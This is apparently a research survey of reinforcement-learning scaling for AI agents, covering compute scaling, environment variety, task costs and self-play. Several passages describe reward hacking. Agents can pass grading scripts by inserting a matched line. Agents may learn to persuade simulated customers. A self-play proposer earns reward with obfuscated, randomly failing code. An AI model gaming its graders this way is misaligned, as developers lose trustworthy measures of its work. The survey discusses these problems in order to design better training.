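| *Qwen-CUA*, last round | Updates | 20 to 1,000 | 0.734 to 0.762 | Held-out computer tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, science agent | Training steps | 1 to 60 | 0.2 to 0.65 | Training tasks |
| Microsoft AI, science version | Steps, length limit and base model | Thousands of steps over several runs | Log-linear rise | Public mathematics and coding tests |

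Even counting from the first step or saved version, the amount of training increases less than a hundredfold in each of the first three runs. Microsoft's run exceeds that, but only by changing the model along the way.

Comparing successive releases covers a longer period but mixes the effect of RL with the effects of other changes. Xiaomi's previous large model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on DeepSWE. Its successor already scored 58.4 before its main RL run began, so almost three-quarters of the improvement between the old model and the end of that run came from other changes. One of these was extensive training to imitate agents' attempts. If RL-trained models produced some of those attempts, earlier RL also contributed to the improvement, but the scores don't show how much.

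Other companies' results raise the same difficulty. *Composer 2 Technical Report* expresses optimism about further scaling, based on a model that combined additional pre-training with RL. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports continued gains from more training steps, but the company had also improved its data and greatly increased the number of environments. In daily use, its engineers also found that the model thought for too long and checked its work excessively, problems that the benchmark scores did not capture.

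The second premise, that RL on sandboxed tasks raises scores steadily as compute grows, is therefore well supported over the range of compute that companies have published. RL has improved already capable agents in coding, office work, computer use and security, including on tasks kept out of training. The premise has much less support for the next several tenfold increases in compute, because none of these agent runs tested a forecast on a much larger budget. Zheng and colleagues did run such a test, but with video games.

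A company planning a $2.6 million run could carry out such a test for 11% more. It would first train the same model with the same recipe for $26,000 and for $260,000, publish a forecast for the full run, and then report the result, whether or not it matched the forecast.

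## Whether more environments keep the gains coming

The third premise is that developers can supply new tasks of suitable difficulty as the agent improves. Software can now generate thousands of practice environments, but more environments help only if they contain something the agent has not already learned. Several studies from 2026 measured how much agents gained as the number and variety of their environments grew.

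### Four ways to add practice

Suppose a company trains an agent in an imitation online shop, where it uses tools to look up and change orders. The company could then add:

- more tasks in the same shop, such as cancelling a different order
- more environments of the same kind, such as a hotel-booking system, where the agent again uses tools to read and change a database
- new kinds of environment, such as a code repository or a desktop that the agent operates with a mouse
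- harder tasks, such as finding one order among thousands of irrelevant records

Environments are easy to overcount because two programs can look different and behave alike. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on behaviour. Two environments count as one if an agent would observe no difference between them, however it acted. By this test, giving the agent new goals in the same shop doesn't create a new environment, because the shop still responds to each action as before.

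### From ten environments to two thousand

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, built 1,978 environments, each consisting of a database collected from the web and tools for using it. They trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments and compared them with a model trained on none. They tested the models on database management, web search, tool use over several turns of conversation, and airline customer service. The average score across the four tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. The score jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then rose more slowly.

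The 20.1-point gain includes the benefit of being trained at all, not only the benefit of more varied environments. The starting score of 18.4% matches the average for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before any of this training. In Dong and colleagues' full recipe, the model imitates 40,000 attempts by a stronger model and then practises on 5,000 RL tasks. They do not report holding the amount of training constant as the number of environments grew. The web search score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which alone accounts for half of the average gain.

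The paper's text gives the average only for the two ends of the curve, which is enough to put an upper limit on the gain per tenfold increase. Going from 10 to 1,978 environments is about 2.3 tenfold increases. If the first ten environments brought no improvement, the gain was 20.1/2.3, or about 8.8 points per tenfold increase. If they did help, it was less. A steady gain at this maximum rate would look like this:

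| Environments | Tenfold increases | Points gained | Points per added environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 0.097 |
| 100 to 500 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 0.015 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 to 1,978 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.003 |

Even log-linear growth would therefore produce large jumps up to 500 environments and small ones afterwards, so the smaller gains don't by themselves indicate a ceiling. Jiaxin Zhang's overview of the field, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026), describes a sharper slowdown, in which the average roughly doubles by a few hundred environments and then plateaus. On that reading, the last fourfold increase in environments added about 2 points, compared with 5.2 in the table. Dong and colleagues describe the later gains as diminishing but still positive.

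### Two smaller studies

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 50, 75 and 85 environments, using the same combination of imitation and RL each time. Scores on a multi-turn tool-use test rose with each increase, but they rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The paper suggests the later environments may have overlapped with earlier ones. However, the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had helped equally.

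*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) built 191 environments and used 140 for imitation and 51 for RL. The researchers varied the number of environments only for imitation. A 4-billion-parameter model improved fastest between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly after that. The smaller sets were subsets of one collection of examples, so a model with fewer environments probably also had fewer examples. That makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of more training.

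In both projects, most of the improvement came before RL. These are scores on the same multi-turn test, although the two teams set it up differently:

| Project and model size | Before training | After imitation | After RL | Share of gain from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EnvFactory*, 4 billion | 33.5 | 44.3 | 48.5 | 72% |
| *EnvFactory*, 8 billion | 41.3 | 46.5 | 49.0 | 68% |
| *EnvScaler*, 4 billion | 25.4 | 34.9 | 38.0 | 75% |
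| *EnvScaler*, 8 billion | 28.9 | 37.0 | 41.9 | 62% |

These shares understate what RL can do, because imitation came first and produced the easiest gains. Song and colleagues raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 37.6 with RL alone, slightly higher than with imitation alone. Xu and colleagues found that RL alone brought smaller and less stable gains than RL combined with imitation.

How closely the training environments resembled the test in subject mattered little. Song and colleagues trained one model on the half of their 140 environments whose descriptions were most like the test's, and another on the other half. Both scored about 32, while a model trained on all 140 scored 34.9, so doubling the number of environments added almost 3 points.

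However, nearly all of these environments and tests involve the same kind of task, using tools to query and change stored data. Dong and colleagues also based some environments on the specifications of real online tool services, and one of their four tests uses services of that type. Jiaxin Zhang notes that developers rarely measure how much generated tasks overlap with the tests.

### Variety with the amount of training held constant

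He, Chen and colleagues published a better-controlled experiment in October 2026, in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the number of environments over a 32-fold range, and separately the number of tasks. Each of these runs used 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, eight attempts at each pairing, and 1,000 updates, so a model trained on more environments practised less in each one. In a third set of runs, they increased the amount of training by raising the number of attempts per pairing.

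They fitted the results with a power law:

L − L∞ = K × D^(−α)

- L is −ln(success rate), so it falls as the agent improves.
- L∞ is the lowest value that L can approach, which corresponds to a ceiling on the success rate.
- D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts.
- K is a constant that sets the size of the initial gap.
- α sets how quickly the gap closes.

For an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems with a Python tool, the fitted values of α were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time and its ceiling is 60%. A tenfold increase would then have these effects:

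| What increases tenfold | α | Share of the gap in L that closes | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% | 51% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% | 48% |
| Attempts per pairing | 0.11 | 22% | 44% |

A second tenfold increase in environments would raise the success rate from 51% to about 56%. The order of the three was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that the researchers tried. They are confident in the order but not in the exact values. They also found that adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

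How much a new environment helps depends heavily on how it differs from existing ones. He and colleagues distinguish a new world, such as a different code repository or app, from a structural variant, such as the same repository with tests that report their results in another format. When they could separate the two, α was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for variants, so variants were worth about as much as new tasks. Changing only the starting data gave 0.07. A structural variant can pass Zhang, Kong and colleagues' behavioural test, so an environment can behave differently without being especially valuable.

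In an Apple study, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in imitation learning. They trained 849 models on up to 64 generated apps. A 9-billion-parameter model did best with 8 apps when trained on 64 to 512 tasks in total, but with 64 apps when trained on 4,096 or more. Testing only small training sets would therefore have made variety look harmful. The fitted ceiling also rose with the number of apps.

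The Apple team also made tasks harder by adding irrelevant records to each app's database. When there were many training tasks, models trained on the most cluttered databases improved clearly more than the others. With larger training sets, reusing each instruction with several different databases also worked better than writing new instructions. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' result for new starting data, but the two teams trained their models and changed the data differently.

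### Repetition or exhaustion

Gains may shrink either because later environments repeat earlier ones or because the model has already learned most of what it can from environments of that kind. In the second case, even environments of that kind that don't repeat earlier ones would add little.

In a study by He and colleagues, replacing 64 variants of one software repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%, with the same number of environments and the same amount of training. In the Apple study, performance levelled off at a lower score with 8 apps than with 64, even though the tasks had not exhausted the apps. With 1,024 tasks per app, the tasks typically used only about half of an app's tools.

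Agent-World's model is also unlikely to have mastered its tasks and run out of things to learn. Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a much stronger model, solved most of them only once in ten attempts. Many may have been too hard for a small model to learn from. When Dong and colleagues generated new tasks aimed at the weaknesses of their 14-billion-parameter agent, its database score rose from 29.5% to 36.3%, then to 38.1% after another round. This suggests that the agent could still learn from suitable tasks of the same kind, although the extra training in each round may also have contributed.

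A direct test would start with an agent whose scores had levelled off and give three kinds of further training, each with the same compute:

1. Train one copy on 500 more environments from the same generator.
2. Train another copy on 500 environments of the same kind built from new worlds.
3. Train a larger model on the original environments.

If only the copy with new worlds improved on unfamiliar tests, the old generator's worlds had been too repetitive. If neither copy improved but the larger model reached a higher score, the original model's size was probably the limit. If all three stayed at the old level, agents probably had little left to learn from environments of that kind, and developers would need harder tasks or a new kind of environment. The comparison of repositories by He and colleagues comes closest to this test, but their agents had not levelled off beforehand.

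Repetition also means that choosing environments well can matter as much as having more of them. *EnvSched* (2026) describes a training program that devotes half of each batch to environments and tasks it has seldom used, and half to tasks likely to produce a mix of successes and failures. This improved results with the same training budget. The project described in *AgentMercury* (2026) generated 43,300 business tasks, but its RL run trained on only 3,200 of them. At that scale, compute limited how many tasks the agent could practise on long before the supply ran out.

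### When mixing tasks helps and when it hurts

All the tasks in a run change the same weights. Mixing them helps when they require the same skills, such as reading a tool's instructions or recovering from an error, because the agent can't rely on the quirks of one environment. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained with RL on ten types of optimisation problem scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, while one trained on three types scored 53.0. The difference is small, but the first model had less than a third as much data for each type.

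Mixing tasks can hurt performance when they reward different habits. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate two kinds of examples. In some, the agent had all the information from the start, and in others it had to ask a simulated user for details.

| Training examples | Score with complete requests | Score with missing details | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 22.0 | 28.9 |
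| Complete requests | 49.5 | 23.5 | 35.8 |
| Conversations | 45.5 | 30.5 | 35.5 |
| Both | 47.0 | 29.5 | 37.0 |

The model trained on the mixture got the best overall score, but on each of these two kinds of request it did slightly worse than a model trained only on examples of that kind. The overall score also includes tests with long texts and missing tools.

A model's average score can rise while its score on one test falls by more. Xu and colleagues' training raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average across all tests from 29.2 to 33.4, but its score on telecom customer service fell from 21.9 to 13.2. In this test, the customer also has to do things, such as restarting a phone. Imitation training caused the drop in score, and RL recovered only a little of it. A model of this size can learn the skill, since Agent-World's training raised the same base model's telecom score from 18.0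 to 50.9. But Agent-World's model got worse at one set of simple tool calls, falling from 90.2 to 83.3.

If training on other tasks damages a skill the agent had mastered, the loss could be hard to reverse. The agent will start failing tasks that use the skill, which restores the training signal, but only if those tasks are still in the mixture. Developers who permanently remove mastered tasks lose this protection, so they need to keep testing the old skills.

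Training on tasks that resemble the intended work does not necessarily prevent these losses. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved skills in other environments better than training on realistic household tasks. Training in environments that required tracking a lot of information and making long plans tended to preserve more. The researchers call this evidence indicative because they compared only a few environments.

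### How far a scaling law reaches

In June 2026, a survey called *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* still listed scaling laws for environments as a question for future research. By the end of October, two teams had fitted such laws and tested their forecasts.

He and colleagues fitted their formula to small training runs on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then forecast a success rate of 51.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained with four times the most compute used in the fit, and the model achieved 51.3%. When they used the same amount of compute mostly on repeated attempts, it achieved 42.9%. Szot and colleagues predicted the results of imitation runs with up to 16 times the compute used in their fit. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula that counted only tasks.

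This is good evidence for scaling laws within a particular system for generating environments, over a limited range. With the amount of RL training held constant, the number of environments varied 32-fold, but the direct comparison of worlds went only from one repository to eight. The Apple law covers 8 to 64 apps and doesn't cover RL. *Agent-World* covers an almost 200-fold range, but lacks the controls needed to establish a law. None of these studies measured how gains change as entirely new kinds of environment are added, or tested its law on the largest commercial models.

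The law from He and colleagues also includes a ceiling, and getting closer to it takes ever more variety. Halving the remaining gap in L would take about 5 times as many worlds, 12 times as many structural variants or 550 times as many repeated attempts. In the final test, the law called for 500 environments, but the researchers' generator could produce only 384 distinct structures, so they made up the difference by placing existing structures in new worlds.

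## What it costs to make good tasks, and how many can be made

The generator built by He and colleagues ran out of new structures, but companies that train commercial agents have two larger sources of tasks. They buy tasks from vendors, who pay people to write them. Vendors can cover almost any office job, but they charge for every task. The companies also extract tasks automatically from public code, which yields hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them small software repairs.

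### How developers make a task

Halluminate, a nine-person start-up in San Francisco, builds practice environments for financial work. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a task from the company's benchmark. The agent has to mark up a statement of work, which sets out what a supplier will deliver, using 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and notes from four meetings. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the agent must find the latest instructions and leave alone the provisions nobody meant to change.

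To make a training task like this one, developers would go through roughly these steps:

1. Choose a setting. Halluminate started from real private-equity deals, removed identifying details, and had working deal professionals write and review the tasks.
2. Build or copy the setting. Here that means the files, emails and notes. A shopping task would need a working copy of a shop's website.
3. Write the instruction. A competent person must be able to succeed from it, but it shouldn't reveal which email contains the final terms.
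4. Write the grader. It might check that every agreed change appears in the document and that the protected provisions are still the same.
5. Check that the task is solvable and hard to cheat. A second expert can attempt it without seeing the answer, while someone else looks for shortcuts, such as a finished contract left in one of the folders.
6. Measure the pass rate by having the current model attempt the task many times. If it never succeeds, the second expert's attempt shows whether the task is hard or impossible.

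Developers may have to return to an earlier step if they find a problem at a later one. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to protect a grader against reward hacking. Copying software is also easy to do badly. A researcher at an AI lab complained that vendors often use AI to produce quick, buggy imitations of websites, which are useless for training.

### What vendors charge

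Barber and Denain's interviews, from early 2026, give the best public picture of prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200–2,000 |
| Rare, very complex software tasks | up to $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

Kourabi and Patel (2026) give the website price in *RL Environments and RL for Science* and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million, which is little for a company of that size. Developers can also write many tasks for one copy and use it again to train later models. If they write 300 tasks for a $300,000 copy of Slack, the copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task.

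Two founders independently estimated that exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as tasks the vendor can also sell to other labs. Buying exclusive tasks keeps rivals from training on them, but it leaves the buyer with far fewer tasks for training its own agent. At those prices, a budget that would buy 1,000 shared tasks buys only 200–250 exclusive ones.

The interviewees did not think experts were the main shortage. One founder said finding them "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a smaller lab worried about contractors who let a language model write their tasks. Supervisors need to know both the subject and what is difficult for current models, and few people do. Another founder said their company could earn more if it produced tasks faster at the required quality.

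Later figures show spending rising, though few cover environments alone. Mercor, a large supplier of expert-made training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. That was 70% more than a year earlier, and 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. The total covers all of Mercor's work, including having experts judge models' answers. Halluminate sells only finance environments, and its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that its annualised revenue had passed the middle of the eight-figure range.

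The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That often-repeated figure is probably a poor guide to what companies actually spend. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and would probably spend three to five times as much going into 2026. Even a fivefold rise from $100 million would be only half of $1 billion.

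### Eight hundred thousand tasks from public code

Software repair tasks are cheaper to make because programmers have already done much of the work. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a code repository, often links to a description of the problem and includes a fix and new tests. The description provides the task's instruction, the fix provides a known solution, and the tests provide the start of a grader.

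Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, turned pull requests into tasks on a very large scale. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University, collected 33.3 million pull requests made on GitHub between 2021 and 2025. They removed any that changed too many files or lines, or that had no recognisable tests, and gave priority to those linked to a reported issue. About a million remained, and an automated system processed each one as follows:

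1. A language model separates the tests from the fix.
2. A building agent adds the tests to the old, broken version of the code and installs the software needed to run it.
3. The agent writes a grading script, which either runs the programmers' own tests or runs new ones that the agent has written.
4. The system runs the script on both the broken version and the fixed one. The script must fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one, or the agent has to revise it.
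5. A language model inspects the script and rejects it if it never runs the code.

The last check matters because a script can distinguish the two versions just by searching the source file for a line from the fix. An agent trained on that task could earn the score by inserting that line anywhere, and a correct fix written differently would fail.

Letting the agent revise its work raised its success rate from 82.6% to 94% on pull requests set aside for testing. On a separate benchmark, the system's model built valid environments for about 85% of the Python pull requests but only 57.5% of those in C and C++, which are harder to install and compile. Full production yielded 717,122 working tasks, 75.9% of the candidates. Another 90,571 tasks came from pull requests without a linked issue and used the programmer's description as the instruction.

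The total of 807,693 tasks is about 2.4% of the pull requests collected. An earlier project, SWE-rebench, kept about 4.7% (21,336 out of 450,000), according to Kourabi and Patel. Keeping so few matters little when the pull requests are free and software does the filtering.

Many of the tasks still have faults. Chen and colleagues found vague instructions, sandboxes that didn't match the stated requirements, and tests that checked something other than what the instructions specified. They built another agent to judge task quality, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 79% of the time. If 60% of the tasks were good and the judge were equally accurate on good and bad ones, it would discard about a fifth of the good tasks, and about 15% of those it kept would still be bad. The collection was 38 times as large as SWE-rebench and, by this judge's standard, about as good.

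Chen and colleagues had a large model attempt the tasks and kept 500,000 successful attempts. Training an 80-billion-parameter model to imitate these raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 50.3% to over 61%, and on a version with other programming languages from about 31% to over 46%. In a separate experiment, RL on the tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the multi-language version from about 32% to a peak of 42%.

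These results show that automatically built tasks can teach a model something, but not that a model needs 800,000 of them, because the researchers did not compare the full collection with a tenth of it. He and colleagues' results suggest that the collection's 52,960 repositories may matter more than its number of tasks. Public code may also be running short of what companies want most. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups partly for their private repositories, which can be turned into new tasks.

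### How many tasks survive checking

In July 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect released a catalogue of about 365,000 tasks: some 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 on the command line and 137,600 in web research. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* explains that they come from 23 existing collections, each with its own format and grading method. The company made them all run in one system, hid the grading files from the agent, and checked some of the collections for faults.

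The checks are simple. The tests must fail if nobody changes the code and pass once the known fix is in place. Prime Intellect repeated failed runs up to ten times to separate broken tasks from unreliable ones. The share that survived varied enormously:

| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
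| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Across the five collections, 52% of the tasks passed Prime Intellect's checks. SWE-rebench-V2 lost every task in some programming languages because their sandboxes didn't work, so better engineering might recover some of the lost tasks. The headline total of 365,000 still counts all 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench-V2, and Prime Intellect had not yet checked every other collection, so the number of usable tasks is smaller.

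Some faults get through these checks. Tests taken from a pull request often check for details of the original programmer's solution, such as the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. An agent that repairs the bug in another way fails. The known fix always passes its own tests, so running it can't reveal the problem. If none of the sixteen attempts at a task happens to use the expected name, they all fail and the agent learns nothing, even if every repair was correct. If one attempt does use it, training rewards the agent for its choice of name.

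### Money, experts or compute

At $1,000 each, $1 billion buys a million tasks. Training on them costs extra, and a widely cited estimate puts the compute at $2,400 per task. It comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, and it covers five uses of each task, in research and production runs. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at a price of $15 per million tokens:

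500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task per run

At $480 per task, using a million tasks in one run would cost $480 million, and using them in five would cost $2.4 billion. The essay argues that a company spending $2,400 on compute for each task should not try to save money by using $100 tasks, because poor tasks waste that compute. Its authors work for Mechanize, which sells such tasks. They also assumed attempts five times as long as those they were seeing at the time. At the shorter length of 100,000 tokens, one run would cost $96 per task.

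Two actual runs cost even less per task. If Xiaomi's $2.6 million run lasted 30 steps, with 1,568 tasks per step, it cost about $55 per task, partly because the model attempted each task 16 times instead of 64. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that an NVIDIA model trained on 2,500 office tasks for about 11 hours on 128 GPUs, or 0.56 GPU-hours per task. At an assumed $10 per GPU-hour, that is about $6 per task. The model's score on a test of office workflows rose from 34.0% to 57.7%.

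| Basis of estimate | Compute per task, one run | For a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, long attempts | $480 | $480 million |
| Erdil and colleagues, shorter attempts | $96 | $96 million |
| Xiaomi's larger model | about $55 | $55 million |
| NVIDIA's office training | about $6 | $6 million |

At Xiaomi's cost, using a task five times would take about $275 of compute. By Mechanize's reasoning, a company with those costs should hesitate to pay $1,000 for an ordinary task, though it might pay that much for one that teaches something unusual.

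Ryan Greenblatt made a similar calculation in a September 2025 essay for Redwood Research. One billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, about the price of an hour of a software engineer's time. It would buy 1 million at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. Greenblatt estimated that the compute for a difficult coding task costs $10 to $1,000, a range that includes all but the lowest of the estimates above.

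Mechanize predicted that companies would spend a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Greenblatt (2025), in the discussion of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, thought this was at least ten times too high for the average environment, because companies also train on many small tasks and pay less for compute than their customers do. The prices that Barber and Denain heard a few months later usually ranged from $200, close to Greenblatt's estimate, to $2,000, close to Mechanize's prediction.

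The largest companies are unlikely to run out of money for tasks before they reach some other limit. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion a year for tasks would be about 5% of its research and development spending. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has $131 billion on hand and has committed roughly $800 billion to compute. A smaller lab could not afford a million tasks at $1,000 each, but it could use free ones.

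The supply of experts is harder to judge. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. If the whole $1,000 per task paid for labour at $100 an hour, a million tasks would take 10 million hours, or about two hours from each expert. But Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and those payments came to roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. That averages $82 per expert over six months, so most cannot have done much paid work. At $100 an hour, $410 million would pay for about 4 million hours. A million tasks would therefore take about 15 months of all the work Mercor's contractors now do, and someone would also have to check the results.

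Whether compute or careful supervision runs short first depends on the kind of task. For ordinary software repairs, compute runs short first. Xiaomi's run had room for about 47,000 tasks, less than 6% of the number in *SWE-Universe*, although many of *SWE-Universe*'s tasks would have been too easy or too hard for Xiaomi's model. Careful supervision is the first shortage for tasks that experts write by hand. Greenblatt expects spending on environments to stay around a tenth of spending on RL compute for this reason. Companies know how to buy more compute quickly, but they can't expand production of good environments as fast.

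Harder tasks may also push prices up. Wu told Shao that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double every six to eight months to stay useful for training the best models. Wu sells environments, so he benefits if buyers believe this. If it is true, and cost rises in proportion to complexity, the equivalent of a $1,000 task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 two years later, and $1 billion would buy between 63,000 and 125,000 of them. Better tools for building environments would reduce the increase.

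### Tasks that stay scarce

*SWE-Universe* filtered out pull requests that were very large or had no tests. These are the ones most like the long, loosely defined projects that agents still need to practise. Prime Intellect's catalogue is similarly skewed, with 83,519 tasks that researchers made by inserting bugs into working code, but only 50 from Senior SWE-Bench, a collection of investigation and design tasks. Senior SWE-Bench is a test, and tests need fewer tasks than training does, but automated methods have not produced tens of thousands of similar tasks.

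Tasks that last for weeks are expensive at every stage. If a project takes an expert 160 hours, one solution costs $16,000 at $100 an hour, and having a second expert confirm that it is solvable costs another $16,000. At that price, $1 billion pays for about 31,000 projects, not counting sandboxes and graders. Longer attempts also cost more in compute. If each attempt takes 5 million tokens, Mechanize's formula gives $4,800 per task per run. Some long projects are easier to supply because a standard of success already exists. When an agent has to rebuild a program, for example, developers can compare the new version's behaviour with the original's.

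Other work has no clear test of success. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions may pass the same unit tests even though some are better designed. For a market analysis or a slide presentation, there may be no tests to run. OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional tasks in 44 occupations, relies on experts to choose between a model's work and a person's. Expert grading is practical for a test but expensive for training. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of sixteen attempts, grading one task costs $400 every time the agent practises it.

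Developers can reduce this cost with a rubric, which is a list of points that good work should satisfy. An expert writes the rubric once, and a model applies it to every attempt. Rubrics work best when quality can be broken into separate points. A grader can easily check whether a report mentions a pending lawsuit, but would find it harder to judge whether the report gives the lawsuit the right weight.

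Many jobs also depend on how other people respond. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine Slack, a browser and a code editor, where a message requesting a new feature can arrive halfway through a task. Developers can write that message in advance, but not a real customer's reaction to an agent's particular offer. They usually have a model play the customer instead, and the agent may learn to persuade that model rather than people. Practising on real websites is often impossible because companies such as Amazon block most agents. Foody adds that professional work depends on each company's own systems, policies and standards, which outsiders can't copy from public sources.

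The main advantage of a sandbox is that sixteen copies of the agent can start from exactly the same point and finish within hours. Work in the physical world doesn't have this advantage. An agent that plans a biology experiment may wait days for the cells to grow, and each of its sixteen attempts uses up materials and laboratory time. A simulator would remove the wait, but only where scientists already understand the biology well enough to predict the result.

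## Whether models can set their own tasks

A company that runs short of suitable tasks, or of experts to write them, could have the model write its own. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes tasks, and another copy, the solver, attempts them. This is the closest counterpart to self-play in Go, where the opponent is always as strong as the player. If the proposer improves along with the solver, the tasks could keep getting harder for as long as training lasts.

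### The proposer–solver loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built an early version of this loop around short Python programs. They gave the model no questions or answers written by people, only one example, a program that returns whatever it receives. Each round then went like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program, with an input for it.
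2. A checker runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use risky system functions or give a different output the second time. The output becomes part of the task.
3. The solver sees two of the three parts (program, input and output) and works out the missing one. When the program is missing, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks the answer.
5. The training program adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

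The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but nothing if s is 0 or 1. For example, the proposer earns 0.75 for a task that the solver passes in two attempts out of eight. This reward scheme steers the proposer towards hard tasks that still provide a training signal.

A coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of mathematics and coding tests. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size that had trained on curated problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model appeared to plateau, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

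### Breaking code in order to repair it

Training only on small Python puzzles limits what a model can learn. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a person who could only experiment with Python would learn the language thoroughly, but not the much larger body of knowledge in real software. In their method, the proposer therefore breaks working code from real repositories and the solver repairs it.

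Suppose the proposer receives a working copy of Astropy, the astronomy library from the earlier example. It works out how to run the tests and picks some that cover time-series tables. It deletes the code that checks for required columns, along with a related function in another file, and makes sure the library still runs. Several tests now fail. The proposer deletes those tests to hide the bug, then submits its changes with a script for running the original tests.

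An automatic check accepts the bug only if:

- the chosen tests pass on the original code
- enough of them fail on the broken code
- deleting tests hides at least some of the failures
- restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass, which shows that every change contributes to the bug.

The solver receives the broken code without its version history, which would reveal the original. In place of a bug report, it sees the deleted tests. It makes eight attempts, each of which earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. If two succeed, then s = 0.25 and the proposer earns:

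1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55

The proposer gets −0.8 if all eight attempts have the same result, and −1 if the bug fails the automatic check. A failed repair can also become a new task, because it leaves the code broken in a different way.

The average reward is highest, at about 0.37, for bugs that the solver fixes roughly a quarter of the time. Almost impossible bugs earn less, although the formula appears to favour them, because eight attempts are too few to distinguish them from impossible ones. If the solver can fix a bug 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three, so the bug's average reward is −0.28.

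Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way for 150 steps. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model that practised in the same repositories on human-written bug reports and tests. But the run used about 2.5 billion tokens, less than Xiaomi's larger model used in a single step, so it shows only the early part of what could be a longer curve.

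### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A Go player can keep beating an equally strong opponent only by getting better at Go, but a proposer can earn its reward from tasks that teach the solver nothing. Wei and colleagues describe a proposer adding a function that fails at random, then scrambling the code so thoroughly that the solver cannot find the function. If the function fails three-quarters of the time, the proposer will keep earning close to its maximum average reward. Banning randomness would not fully close the loophole, because whether the function fails could depend on the exact text of the solver's code.

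A proposer could also get stuck on one kind of difficulty without any such trick. If it sets long multiplication problems, for example, it can add more digits whenever the solver improves and keep the success rate where it was. The tasks would get harder indefinitely while teaching the solver less and less of general use.

For these reasons, Wei and colleagues advise against running this kind of self-play to its limit, as one would in Go. They suggest basing tasks on a large, varied collection of real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. They also doubt that self-play alone can improve how a model communicates with people, since two copies could develop a more efficient language of their own.

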